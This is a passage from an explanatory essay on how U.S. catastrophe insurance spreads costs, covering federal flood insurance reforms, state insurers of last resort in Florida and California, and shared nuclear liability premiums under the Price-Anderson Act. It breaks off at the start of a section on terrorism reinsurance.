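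Homeowners in New Jersey started a group called Stop FEMA Now. Greater New Orleans, Inc., a business development organization, formed a national coalition, and realtors and home builders lobbied with it. Waters herself called for a delay. Mississippi's insurance commissioner sued FEMA. In January 2014 Congress used a spending bill to block the end of grandfathering, and two weeks later the Senate voted 67 to 32 to postpone most of the other increases.

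The House passed its own, more permanent bill on March 4 by 306 to 91. The Senate passed it nine days later by 72 to 22, and President Obama signed it that month. Nearly all the opponents were Republicans.

Homeowners had a lot to lose if flood insurance subsidies ended. Ge, Lam and Lewis (2025) found in *The Effect of Insurance Premiums on the Housing Market* that removing the subsidies lowered house prices by 2% on average, mainly for properties exposed to rising seas. That is $8,000 on a $400,000 house, and whoever owns the house when the subsidy ends bears the whole loss.

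The bill's sponsors fit the theory that legislators protect their constituents. Senator Robert Menendez represented New Jersey, and Representative Michael Grimm represented Staten Island, which Sandy had flooded. But the flood-prone states of Florida, Texas, Louisiana, New Jersey and New York had only 108 House seats between them, so most of the bill's 306 votes came from elsewhere.

Members of Congress from other states could help their colleagues at little political risk, because hardly any of their own voters would notice. The Treasury would lend the program whatever money it lacked. Congress also moved slightly toward flat pricing by adding an annual surcharge of $25 to every policy on a primary home and $250 to every other policy, regardless of risk.

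The vote totals can't show whether members were protecting their constituents or thought the increases were unfair to people who had followed the rules when they bought. A better test would compare each member's vote with the number of owners in the district who were about to lose a discount.

Congress kept the increases for second homes and businesses, possibly because people with second homes usually vote somewhere else and businesses don't vote. A family in its only home is also more sympathetic than the owner of a beach house. But sympathy for poor owners can't be the whole explanation, because the discounts depended on the building and the flood map instead of on income. In *Flood Money*, Wriggins (2014) criticized the subsidies for having no basis in need.

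### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA made the next move toward risk-based premiums, and it did not need a new law to change how it calculated the full price. Its current method, Risk Rating 2.0, uses historical flood data and commercial catastrophe models to estimate the expected loss for each property. The price depends on factors such as the distance to water, the kinds of flood that could reach the building, its elevation and the cost of rebuilding it. Flood zones no longer set the price, though they still determine who has to buy insurance.

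Van Doren describes the change as a response to private competition. FEMA had planned to introduce the new rates in October 2020, but the Trump administration delayed them until October 2021, after the presidential election. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York then resisted them because some of his constituents on Long Island faced eventual increases of up to 500%.

FEMA estimated that 23% of existing policyholders would pay less immediately and 77% would pay more, most of them by no more than $10 a month in the first year. These figures understate the full change because federal law limits annual increases to 18% for most primary homes and 25% for most other discounted properties. GAO calculated in 2023 that the median premium was $689 and would have to rise to $1,288 to match the risk.

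If an owner pays $800 for a policy with a full price of $4,000, and the premium rises 18% a year, it reaches the full price in the tenth year. Over the nine years before that, the owner pays about $18,000 for coverage that would cost $36,000 at the full price. A Long Island owner facing a 500% increase would take eleven years to reach the full price. New buyers generally pay the full price from the start, so owners of identical neighboring homes can pay very different amounts depending on when they bought their policies.

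GAO estimated that these limits would cost a total of $27 billion between 2022 and 2037. Neptune Flood, which sells private flood insurance and would gain from a smaller federal program, quotes GAO's estimate in *Transitioning NFIP Policies to the Private Market* (2025).

Better data changed flood premiums, which supports the idea that ignorance of the risk had helped keep them uniform. The change was slow because Congress had already limited how fast a policyholder's premium could rise.

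### Lawsuits and short extensions

Louisiana and nine other states sued in 2023 to stop Risk Rating 2.0. Frank (2026) reported in *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* that the Trump administration's Justice Department was still defending the method against this Republican-led challenge in August 2026. Administrations of both parties have defended the new prices, and both a Democratic senator from New York and Republican officials from Louisiana have opposed them. Politicians' positions here seem to depend more on where their voters live than on party.

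Congress has not reversed the new prices as it did in 2014. It has passed 36 short extensions of the program since the end of fiscal year 2017 without agreeing on long-term reform. The program lapsed during the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, when FEMA could not sell or renew policies and its borrowing limit fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. The current extension runs through December 11, 2026. As long as Congress only extends the program, FEMA can keep raising bills toward risk-based premiums under existing law.

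In May 2026 a council the president had appointed to review FEMA recommended changing the flood maps and the rating method. It also proposed a "take-out" program, which would move federal policies to private insurers, as Florida already does with policies from its state property insurer. Insurers would presumably choose the policies they expected to profit from, leaving the government with those that are still underpriced.

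### The case for a 52% subsidy

The best case against full-risk pricing is Gruber and Solomon's *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World* (July 2026). They estimate that the ideal subsidy is 52%, about what they calculate the program provided before the recent reform. At that rate, an owner whose fair premium is $4,000 would pay $1,920.

Their model compares two benefits of a subsidy with one cost. The cost is moral hazard, meaning more building in floodplains and less effort to protect homes. One benefit is lower spending on disaster aid, because when premiums rise, some owners drop their insurance and FEMA has to help more of them after a flood. This is the Samaritan's dilemma again, and the model estimates its size.

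The other benefit is protection against reclassification risk, the danger of learning that a home is riskier than anyone thought. An annual policy covers this year's flood but not the higher premium that follows when a new climate projection triples the estimated risk, and no private insurer sells cover for that increase. If the fair premium rises from $1,000 to $3,000, an owner with a 52% subsidy pays $960 more a year instead of $2,000 more. Gruber and Solomon estimated the model's five key parameters using several methods and found that the two benefits significantly outweighed the cost.

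Owners respond to price. *To Improve Is to Change?* (Ortega and Petkov, 2024) found that Risk Rating 2.0 led more policyholders to leave the program and fewer new ones to join, though the effects were very uneven. But some of those who left bought other insurance, and an owner who switches to a private policy doesn't add to the cost of disaster aid. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) found that the number of federal policies had fallen from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million, and that growth in the private market had offset the decline. Private policies were 14% of the total in 2025, or roughly 700,000.

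The saving on aid is also smaller than it first appears, because most of a subsidy goes to people who would have bought insurance anyway. A subsidy pays for itself only if

*f × a > s*

where *s* is the subsidy as a share of the fair premium, *f* is the share of buyers who would otherwise have no insurance, and *a* is the share of their losses that aid would cover. In the earlier example, the discount was 40% and aid covered half of losses, so at least 80% of buyers would have to be people who would otherwise go without. With a 52% subsidy and the same level of aid, the saving could never cover the cost.

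Actual aid is usually much less generous than that. FEMA's grants to uninsured households are typically a few thousand dollars, while flood insurance claims average tens of thousands. Special appropriations after large disasters add to the total, but it would still be hard to justify a 52% subsidy by the savings on aid alone.

Gruber and Solomon, however, ask whether the subsidy makes society as a whole better off. In that kind of calculation, money that goes to an owner who would have bought insurance anyway can count as a transfer from taxpayers rather than a loss. Whether that transfer is harmless depends on who receives it. Qin and Voorheis (2026) concluded in *Flood Risk, Insurance, and Housing in the United States* that floodplain households are less disadvantaged than earlier research suggested, although some low-income owners remain uninsured. Subsidizing every policy is an expensive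 way to reach those owners.

The reclassification argument is harder to dismiss, because someone who bought a house in 1995 could not have known the flood risk a 2021 model would estimate. But this is a much stronger reason to protect people who already owned their homes when the estimate changed, as grandfathering did, than to subsidize someone who builds on the same street next year knowing the new estimate. A uniform subsidy covers both groups, so it creates more moral hazard than is needed to protect existing owners. Access to the federal program already appears to have raised the population of riskier counties by 4% to 5%, mostly because residents stayed.

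Governments can also keep people insured by requiring them to buy coverage. Wagner (2022) found in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones bought flood insurance, even though premiums were only two-thirds of their expected costs. Since so many went uninsured despite a one-third discount, price is probably not the main obstacle. Federal law already requires flood insurance for homes with federally backed mortgages in mapped floodplains, and GAO calls this requirement the primary reason people buy it. About 43% of properties in those floodplains have flood insurance, compared with 2% elsewhere.

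Better information about flood risk may also increase coverage. Mulder (2021) found that, with premiums held fixed, the share of homes with insurance more than doubled in the two years after new maps classified them as high-risk. Part of that increase may have come from the purchase requirement, which applies once a home is mapped as high-risk. GAO estimates that about 13 million high-risk properties lie outside the mapped areas, so better maps could lead many more owners to buy insurance without a subsidy.

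Even if 52% is the right figure, it doesn't support a flat premium. Owners of riskier property would still pay more, just as farmers with riskier crops do under the federal discount on crop insurance. France, by contrast, adds the same percentage surcharge to every property insurance policy, whether the property is on a hilltop or beside a river.

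## State property insurers of last resort

Ordinary home insurance in the United States covers fire and wind but not floods. Where the risk of fire or wind damage is high, private insurers often turn owners away, and more than thirty states have an insurer of last resort that will sell to them. Two of the largest are Florida's Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, which the legislature created in 2002, and the California FAIR Plan, which dates from 1968.

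| | Florida's Citizens | California FAIR Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A not-for-profit company created by the state | A pool of the private insurers that sell property insurance in the state |
| Who may buy | Owners with no private offer within 20% of Citizens' price | Owners who can't find a private policy |
| Who sets the rate | Citizens proposes it and the state regulator decides, within a legal cap on increases | The plan proposes it and the elected insurance commissioner decides |
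| Who pays when money runs out | Citizens' customers first, then nearly everyone in Florida with property or car insurance | Private insurers, which can pass part of the bill to their own customers |

Both insurers charge more to insure a house on the beach or in a dry canyon than one in a city. A cross-subsidy still arises when the premiums on risky houses are too low to cover their owners' losses and other people make up the difference after a disaster.

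### Florida's cap on increases

Florida froze Citizens' rates in 2007, and from 2010 it capped annual increases at 10% for any one policy. A 2021 law raised the cap by one percentage point each year, from 11% in 2022 to 15% in 2026 and later years. Since 2023 the cap for second homes has been 50%.

The cap was far below the increase Citizens needed. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its homeowners' rates in early 2022 needed to rise by more than 91% to reach the indicated rate, which actuaries calculate to cover expected claims and costs. Suppose an owner paid $3,000 in 2021 and the indicated premium stayed at $5,730 for the next five years.

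| Year | Cap | Highest premium allowed | Gap to the indicated premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11% | $3,330 | $2,400 |
| 2023 | 12% | $3,730 | $2,000 |
| 2024 | 13% | $4,214 | $1,516 |
| 2025 | 14% | $4,804 | $926 |
| 2026 | 15% | $5,525 | $205 |

Even with the largest increase every year, this owner would pay about $7,000 less over the five years than the indicated premiums. If the indicated premium had risen by 12% a year, the annual gap would have widened to about $3,500 by 2026.

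The cap did not apply to private insurers, so Citizens became cheaper by comparison as private insurers raised their prices. Citizens grew from fewer than 450,000 policies at the end of 2019 to 1.41 million in October 2023. The low price was part of the reason, but several private insurers also failed in 2022 and others stopped renewing policies, which left many owners with no other source of coverage.

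Ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for the cap. *The 30th Anniversary of Hurricane Andrew* (2022) describes how insurers came to rely on catastrophe models to price such risks after the 1992 hurricane. Citizens' actuaries could calculate the gap.

If a storm exhausts Citizens' reserves and reinsurance, Citizens first adds a surcharge of up to 15% to its own customers' premiums. It can then levy an assessment of up to 10% a year on nearly every property and casualty policy in the state, including car insurance, until it has cleared the deficit. A renter in Orlando who pays $2,000 a year for car insurance could owe up to $200 more a year because of damage to houses on the coast.

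Florida has spread Citizens' losses across the state before. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 left Citizens with deficits, the legislature covered $715 million with tax money. From 2007 until 2015, policyholders across the state also paid a charge of 1.4%, later reduced to 1%. At 1.4%, the renter would have paid $28 a year. Few people would call a legislator about that amount, but a coastal owner facing another $2,400 might well do so.

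### California after the Los Angeles fires

California has no fixed cap, but Proposition 103, a 1988 ballot measure, requires insurers to get the commissioner's approval before they raise home insurance rates. Until the end of 2024, the state also barred them from using catastrophe models to set wildfire rates and from passing reinsurance costs on to customers. Allstate stopped selling new home policies there in 2022 and State Farm in 2023. The number of FAIR Plan policies more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, to about 450,000.

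The FAIR Plan's own rates lagged too. It asked for a 48.8% increase and got 15.7% in 2023. Then the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025 caused losses it estimated at about $4 billion. In February the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, let it collect $1 billion from private insurers, its first assessment in more than thirty years.

The FAIR Plan divided the $1 billion among insurers by market share, and the state let them recover half of it from their own policyholders through a temporary fee. An insurer with 10% of the market would owe $100 million and could pass on $50 million. If it had 800,000 customers, they would pay an average of $62.50 each, wherever in California they lived. For any assessment beyond the first $1 billion, insurers could ask to pass on the whole amount.

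California puts some of the cost of assessments on insurers' owners, whereas Florida puts all of it on policyholders. An insurer can reduce its share of future assessments by selling fewer policies in California, which would push more property owners onto the FAIR Plan, even though California's approach may seem fairer to customers.

Prices have since come closer to reflecting risk. The FAIR Plan asked for a further 35.8% increase, and its rates rose by an average of 29.1% on October 15, 2026 (*California FAIR Plan Rates To Jump Nearly 30% In October*, Los Cerritos Community News, 2026). Private insurers may now use catastrophe models and include reinsurance costs when setting rates, generally on condition that they sell more policies in fire-prone areas. A 2025 law lets the FAIR Plan spread the cost of a disaster over time by borrowing through bonds.

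Some politicians want the state to take on more of the risk. Jane Kim, a 2026 candidate for California insurance commissioner, proposed a state-run disaster pool. Her opponent and several people in the industry said the plan was not financially workable (Sellers, 2026, *Jane Kim's plan to remake California insurance draws fire*).

### Recovering losses in other states

Strict rate regulation may also shift costs across state lines without any assessment. *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) covers home insurers' rate filings in 49 states and Washington, D.C., mostly from 2009 to 2019. In the median filing, the insurer received half the rate increase it had calculated that it needed.

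They ranked the states by this ratio and divided them into three groups. California and North Carolina were among the strictest, while Virginia and New Hampshire were among the loosest. Because most insurers sell in many states, they could compare how the same company changed its prices under different regulators.

After large losses in other states, the average insurer raised its rates in the loosest states by an estimated extra 0.94% a year, more than a quarter of those states' usual annual increase of 3.3%. It hardly changed its rates in the strictest states. The extra increases followed losses in strict or moderately strict states, such as California, but not losses in other loose states, such as Virginia or New Hampshire.

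If insurers were raising rates because a disaster anywhere led them to raise their estimates of risk everywhere, a storm in Virginia would raise prices in New Hampshire as well. As a further check, Oh and colleagues compared quotes for one standard policy in 514 ZIP codes along borders between strict and loose states, where the weather is nearly the same on both sides. After a disaster in a distant strict state, insurers with substantial business there raised their rates by 3% to 6% more on the loose side of the border.

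An extra 0.94% on a $2,000 policy is about $19 a year, but insurers rarely reverse such increases. The study projected that customers in the most loosely regulated states would pay $2.4 billion over ten years because of losses in stricter ones. It also estimated that rates in the strictest states would have grown 13 percentage points faster if their regulators had behaved like those elsewhere.

State regulators dispute the conclusion. *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft white paper by the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Task Force, argues that insurers must justify their rates with data from each state, and that competitors would undercut any insurer that charged too much. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association likewise told Fox Business that states forbid excessive rates (*Will hurricanes and wildfires cause insurance prices to rise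 nationwide?*).

The legal rule doesn't exclude spillovers between states. Estimates of future catastrophe losses are so uncertain that a regulator looking at one rate filing would struggle to tell whether an extra 1% came from caution or from a shortfall in another state. Competition is a stronger reason to doubt the spillovers, but the study found that it was too limited to prevent them.

The effect is also too small to explain the steep price increases of recent years. Ben Keys, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this point in Wharton's *Climate impacts put insurance commissioner races in the spotlight* and emphasizes that Americans have been moving to more disaster-prone places. But strict regulation may do more damage in the states that have it. The 2026 Journal of Finance version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* reports that strict regulation also led more insurers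 to leave those states. Some of their former customers would need an insurer of last resort.

### The case for holding rates down

Defenders of rate limits point out that most owners can't go without home insurance because mortgage lenders require it. An owner who can't afford a doubled premium may have to sell, and the higher premium will lower the sale price, as happened with flood insurance.

Large premium increases can also harm the wider housing market. *Measuring the Impact of Property Insurance Premiums on the Mortgage Market* (Meisenzahl, Polacek and colleagues, 2026) found that higher premiums reduced mortgage lending, especially refinancing. *Climate Risk and the U.S. Insurance Gap* (Sastry, Scharlemann and colleagues, 2024) found that underinsurance was widespread, particularly among the most financially vulnerable households, and that lack of money was a significant reason. If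 premiums jumped, some of these households would probably cut their coverage further.

Consumer advocates add that insurers may overcharge when no one checks their rates. Americans for Financial Reform counts only 15 states that require approval before an increase takes effect (*States must strengthen oversight of homeowners insurance rate increases*). Some of the evidence from Oh and colleagues supports the advocates, since premiums in the states with the loosest rules grew faster than expected losses. The study attributes much of that growth to losses in stricter states, but customers in the loose states were overcharged either way.

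As with flood insurance, these arguments are stronger for existing owners than for new buyers. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 275* (2026) would have made roughly this distinction by lifting Citizens' cap for new policies only. It died in a House subcommittee in March 2026.

### How Citizens shrank

Florida still raised prices and shrank Citizens. In December 2022 the legislature ended a rule that made property insurers pay the legal fees of customers who sued them and won. An industry spokesman said in News4JAX's *Citizens Insurance proposes first rate cut in a decade* (2025) that Florida had almost 100,000 such lawsuits a year, about 80% of the national total.

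The legislature also made it harder to stay with Citizens by requiring existing customers to leave at renewal if a private insurer offers comparable coverage for no more than 20% above Citizens' price. Suppose an owner pays $4,000 and Citizens raises the premium by the full 15%, to $4,600. A private offer of $5,520 would then end the owner's eligibility, so the bill could rise by 38% in one year despite the cap.

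Private insurers took over more than 546,000 policies from Florida's Citizens in 2025 (PropertyCasualty360, *Florida's Citizens proposes first premium cut in a decade*, 2025). Citizens had 336,000 policies left by March 2026 (Citizens Property Insurance, *Citizens’ 2026 Multiperil Rates to Drop Statewide*, 2026) and 196,000 in December, 86% below the 2023 peak (Sczesny, *Citizens CEO Tim Cerio to step down as insurer’s policy count falls*, 2026).

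In mid-2025, Citizens' board voted to request an average rate increase of 15%, the most the law allowed. That December it asked for a 2.6% cut instead, and in January 2026 the regulator approved a cut of 8.7%, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

Floridians as a whole have seen much less relief. Sellers (2026) reports in *Florida home insurance premiums are falling in most counties, but only just* that the average home insurance premium rose 35% after the 2022 reforms and has fallen only 2.9% from its peak. That leaves it about 31% higher than before the increase. State legislators let these increases stand, unlike Congress after the 2012 flood insurance law.

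Florida closed the gap partly by raising premiums and partly because fewer lawsuits, quieter hurricane seasons and cheaper reinsurance lowered the indicated rate. As a result, politicians never had to defend the full 91% increase. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the legal reforms and how much from good weather.

For now, drivers and inland homeowners are much less likely to pay for Citizens' losses. Citizens bought $2.82 billion of reinsurance for the 2026 hurricane season, enough to pay claims from a storm expected once in 360 years without charging an assessment (Citizens Property Insurance, 2026). That protection depends partly on Citizens staying small. If a major hurricane bankrupted several private insurers, many of their customers would return to Citizens, and the 15% cap would again limit how fast it could raise their premiums.

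## Shared nuclear accident premiums under the Price-Anderson Act

If an accident at one U.S. reactor causes more damage than that reactor's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's large reactors split the next $15 billion or so equally. Florida's Citizens spreads losses in a similar way, since after a hurricane it can charge drivers who live far from the coast for part of the cost.

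Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability for an accident. At first, the government promised to pay claims that exceeded private insurance coverage. Since a 1975 amendment, reactor operators have gradually taken on that obligation.

### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, gives the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

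| Source of money | Amount for one accident | Does the charge depend on the plant's risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurance policy | $500 million | Yes, to some extent |
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | Up to about $158 million each, or $15 billion | No |
| A surcharge of up to 5% on those premiums | Up to about $7.9 million each, or $750 million | No |
| Congress | Whatever it decides | No charge in advance |

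Only American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the site policy. Sites with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. The NRC raised the required cover from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional association.

Retrospective premiums are collected only after a loss, so operators pay almost nothing for the shared layer until an accident uses up a site policy. Even then, operators pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, paying the full $158 million for one reactor would take more than six years, and payments for all 95 reactors would total about $2.3 billion a year. If victims need the money sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for an advance, which the operators repay with interest.

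Above these amounts, the law limits the operators' liability and commits Congress to review the accident and decide on further compensation. It doesn't specify where the money would come from, but the current statute (*42 U.S.C. § 2210*, OpenJurist) expressly allows Congress to tax the operators.

No American accident has required money from the shared layer. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available from private policies.

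In 1975 the responsible committee described the expiry date as a way to make Congress reassess the law. Earlier renewals ran for 10 to 20 years, but in 2024 Congress renewed the system for 40, so that it covers any reactor licensed by the end of 2065 for as long as that reactor operates.

### The same bill for safe and unsafe plants

Suppose an accident causes $5.25 billion of damage. The site policy pays $500 million, which leaves $4.75 billion. An equal split among 95 reactors is $50 million each, which would take just over two years to pay under the yearly limit.

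Suppose that 19 of the 95 reactors are four times as likely as the others to have such an accident. If operators split the loss in proportion to risk, they would owe $31.25 million for each of the 76 safer reactors and $125 million for each of the 19 riskier ones. Under the actual rule, they owe $50 million for every reactor, which includes a cross-subsidy of $18.75 million for each safer reactor and saves $75 million for each riskier one.

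Each reactor has the same maximum premium regardless of location, even though an accident at the Limerick plant outside Philadelphia could harm far more people than one at the Cooper plant in rural Nebraska. The 95 reactors in the pool include San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which stopped producing electricity in 1992.

The equal split also weakens incentives, as the flat premium did for firm B in the two-firm example. If an operator's precautions at one reactor lower the pool's expected costs, that reactor's share of the saving is only about 1%.

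But operators have other reasons to be careful. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again, and its cleanup cost about $1 billion, much more than the owner's property insurance covered. A flat premium for public liability coverage weakens safety incentives less when the same accident would also destroy the operator's most valuable asset.

### The power to charge by hazard

Congress didn't require the shared premium to be flat. *Public Law 94-197* (1975) set the standard amount at $2 million to $5 million per reactor but let the NRC charge individual plants less, based on their size, location and "other factors pertaining to the hazard".

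Cannon (1975), in *H.R. 8631*, a White House file on the bill, advised President Ford to sign it. The file includes the report of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which gives the reasons for this design. The idea of a retrospective premium came from the nuclear insurance pools. The committee wanted the premium to replace the government's promise as soon as reasonably feasible, and it allowed lower charges for some plants only if the NRC found them warranted.

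The committee set the $5 million ceiling so that smaller utilities could still raise capital. This concern explains why the charge was low better than why it was flat, because a discount for size would have helped a utility with one small reactor.

The committee also relied on the NRC's licensing and inspections, rather than the premium, to prevent accidents. It thought a serious accident extremely unlikely. It cited a new government study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, which estimated that 100 reactors would have an accident causing $150 million of damage about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a $5 million premium had an expected cost of about $5,000 a year per reactor. Few officials would have thought it worth ranking every plant by risk to adjust so small a charge.

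Some public utilities also worried that a shared premium would count as guaranteeing another company's debts and so violate their state constitutions, which barred them from lending their credit. The committee insisted that each utility would be paying a premium for its own insurance. That argument would have been easier to make if the premium had depended on the utility's own risk.

In the *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988*, Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor and replaced the sentence that let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charge less for a lower hazard with a hardship provision. If an owner of several reactors can't afford a year's payment, or if two accidents happen in one year, the NRC can postpone part of the premium, but the operator must pay it later with interest.

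The premium was probably already flat in practice when the 1988 law removed the legal basis for risk-based charges and made the charges large enough to matter. Before that law, the NRC put the shared layer at $540 million, which is exactly $5 million from each of 108 reactors and leaves no room for discounts. The law is therefore probably a weaker example of drift toward flat pricing than it appears.

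Later reviews still focus on what operators can afford. In *SECY-21-0072*, Hanson (2021) approved a draft of the NRC's latest report to Congress on the act. The draft's chapter on higher retrospective premiums measures their effect on companies' earnings and cash flow and tests them against criteria for financial hardship.

The written record supports industrial policy and concern for weaker firms as explanations for the low charge. It has less evidence about why the rate was flat, but the flat rate may have lasted because nobody had much to gain from challenging it. Even at today's maximum of $158 million, Rasmussen's estimate would put the expected cost at no more than $158,000 per reactor per year, a small fraction of the average premium for a site policy.

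### Small and modular reactors

The law makes exceptions for size, but they follow fixed thresholds. A group of reactors at one site counts as a single reactor if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and the total is no more than 1,300 megawatts. In a Congressional Research Service example, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million.

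A lone 120-megawatt reactor would have the same $165.9 million maximum. Per megawatt, that is six times the maximum for the six-reactor plant and more than ten times the maximum for a single 1,300-megawatt reactor.

Reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums to the shared layer. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which could produce 462 megawatts and still be exempt. Its owner would need a private policy of between $4.5 million and $74 million, and the federal government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million. Taxpayers would therefore be responsible for at least $486 million. Large reactors have not had this kind of federal coverage since 1982.

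The NRC sets how much private insurance the smallest reactors must carry, using a formula that includes the reactor's capacity and the local population density. Federal rules therefore already take location into account when setting required coverage, which shows that doing so is practical. The insurer still sets the price.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in its *R Sheet On Price-Anderson* that insurance law should adapt to smaller designs with safety features that can rule out meltdowns. The flat charge penalizes a new reactor of more than 100 megawatts that is much safer than existing ones. But a new design has no operating record, so a discount would have to rely on engineering analysis, much of it from the company selling the reactor.

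### Private insurers that grade the same plants

Private insurers charge nuclear plants different prices for the risks they cover themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and calculates an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to the site policy's premium. In the limited data available, this factor correlates with NRC reports on the plants and with a private safety index.

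Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred an accident rate from insurers' premiums. The rate was damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas Rasmussen's study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can price rare disasters, but the insurers were right to be more cautious than the government.

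The shared layer is still hard to price, even with this evidence. Damage to a reactor core often stays inside the plant, as most of it did at Three Mile Island. An insurer that can estimate how often cores will melt still has to estimate how often the public will suffer more than $500 million of harm, which has never happened in the United States. The site policy also caps what insurers pay, which limits their losses if their estimates are badly wrong.

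The industry has gone further in pricing damage to its own property. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up the plant after an accident. The only company that currently provides it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, which means that its customers own it. (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that developers of the most capable AI models might need a mutual of their own.)

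NEIL bases its premiums partly on grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The grades are confidential, like regulators' ratings of American banks, so outsiders can't tell how much a poor grade raises a plant's premium.

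According to Duke Energy's annual reports, NEIL can also charge its members after a loss, up to ten times their annual premium, if claims exhaust its funds. A member that pays a higher premium because of its risk therefore also faces a higher maximum charge after another member's accident. The Price-Anderson system could work the same way, for example by setting each reactor's share of a loss in proportion to its premium for the site policy.

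The companies that accept flat premiums under federal law have chosen differentiated premiums in NEIL, a mutual they own. One likely reason is that NEIL regularly pays claims, for fires and broken equipment as well as for radiation, so careful owners notice how much careless ones cost them. The shared federal layer has never cost the companies anything. NEIL can also use the confidential grades without needing a legislature to approve the resulting premiums.

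### Whether operators police each other

Companies that must pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. The best evidence that nuclear operators do so is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes annual meetings at which chief executives learned how every company's plants had performed, so that the head of a poorly run plant faced embarrassment in front of his peers.

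Plants did become more reliable. INPO's president said in 2010 that the typical number of automatic shutdowns per reactor had fallen from about seven a year in the early 1980s to zero. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and competitive electricity markets later gave owners more reason to avoid shutdowns.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the strength and the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticized its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a scathing assessment to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's two top executives soon left. The other operators had known about the problem, but they couldn't force the company to fix it until the regulator had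 closed the plant.

Peer review can also miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

Operators have clearly monitored each other, but shared liability was probably not the main reason. The 1975 law had already made them share the cost of accidents, yet they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after an accident happened. At the time, an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor.

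Operators had much more to lose from a national shutdown than from the shared premiums. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. At $40 per megawatt-hour, that is about $315 million of electricity, nearly 13 times the $24.7 million that the reactor could owe in a year under Price-Anderson. In Japan, every reactor was out of service by May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima disaster. An operator that fears losing its license because of a competitor's accident will monitor that competitor even if the two share no insurance.

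Liability may matter more now that a few companies own many of the plants. A company with one reactor pays about 1% of any shared loss, but a company with 20 pays 21%, or as much as $3.2 billion, which gives it a much stronger reason to care how other operators behave. But the bankruptcy of one large owner could also leave many premiums unpaid. According to 2002 testimony to the United States Senate, the way the industry was consolidating might make such shortfalls more likely. The law lets the NRC guarantee missing payments, in which case the public would bear the risk of default.

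### The argument over subsidy

Critics object less to the equal split than to the liability limit itself, which they say subsidizes nuclear power. GAO's 1980 *Analysis of the Price Anderson Act* called the arrangement a subsidy. The Fukushima accident has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident in the United States, involving three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for damage above the limit.

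Supporters reply that operators fund nearly all of the guaranteed cover, that taxpayers have paid very little, and that victims can collect more quickly and reliably than by suing a utility that might go bankrupt. For large reactors, the industry does fund all the cover up to the liability limit, through site policies and retrospective premiums. Abolishing the limit would not necessarily get victims more money, because a utility might have too few assets to pay for a disaster.

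But this reply doesn't address damage above the limit, for which operators pay no premium. Estimates of that protection's value vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 a year per reactor in 2008, while the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had estimated about $22 million in 1990. The value is hard to estimate mainly because, like the right price for the shared layer, it depends on the probability of an accident larger than any the country has had.

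The liability limit also favors dangerous plants over safe ones. A reactor four times as likely as another to cause a $90 billion disaster gets four times as much free protection above the limit. Risk-based premiums within the shared layer would not remove this advantage unless the government also charged operators for the coverage above it.

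## Terrorism reinsurance without a premium

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) commits the US Treasury to paying part of insurers' losses after a large terrorist attack. Insurers pay nothing in advance. As with the shared premiums on nuclear reactors, the money comes in only after a loss, but the Treasury would collect it from businesses across the country, most of which are very unlikely targets. No attack has yet triggered the program.

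### Who pays after an attack

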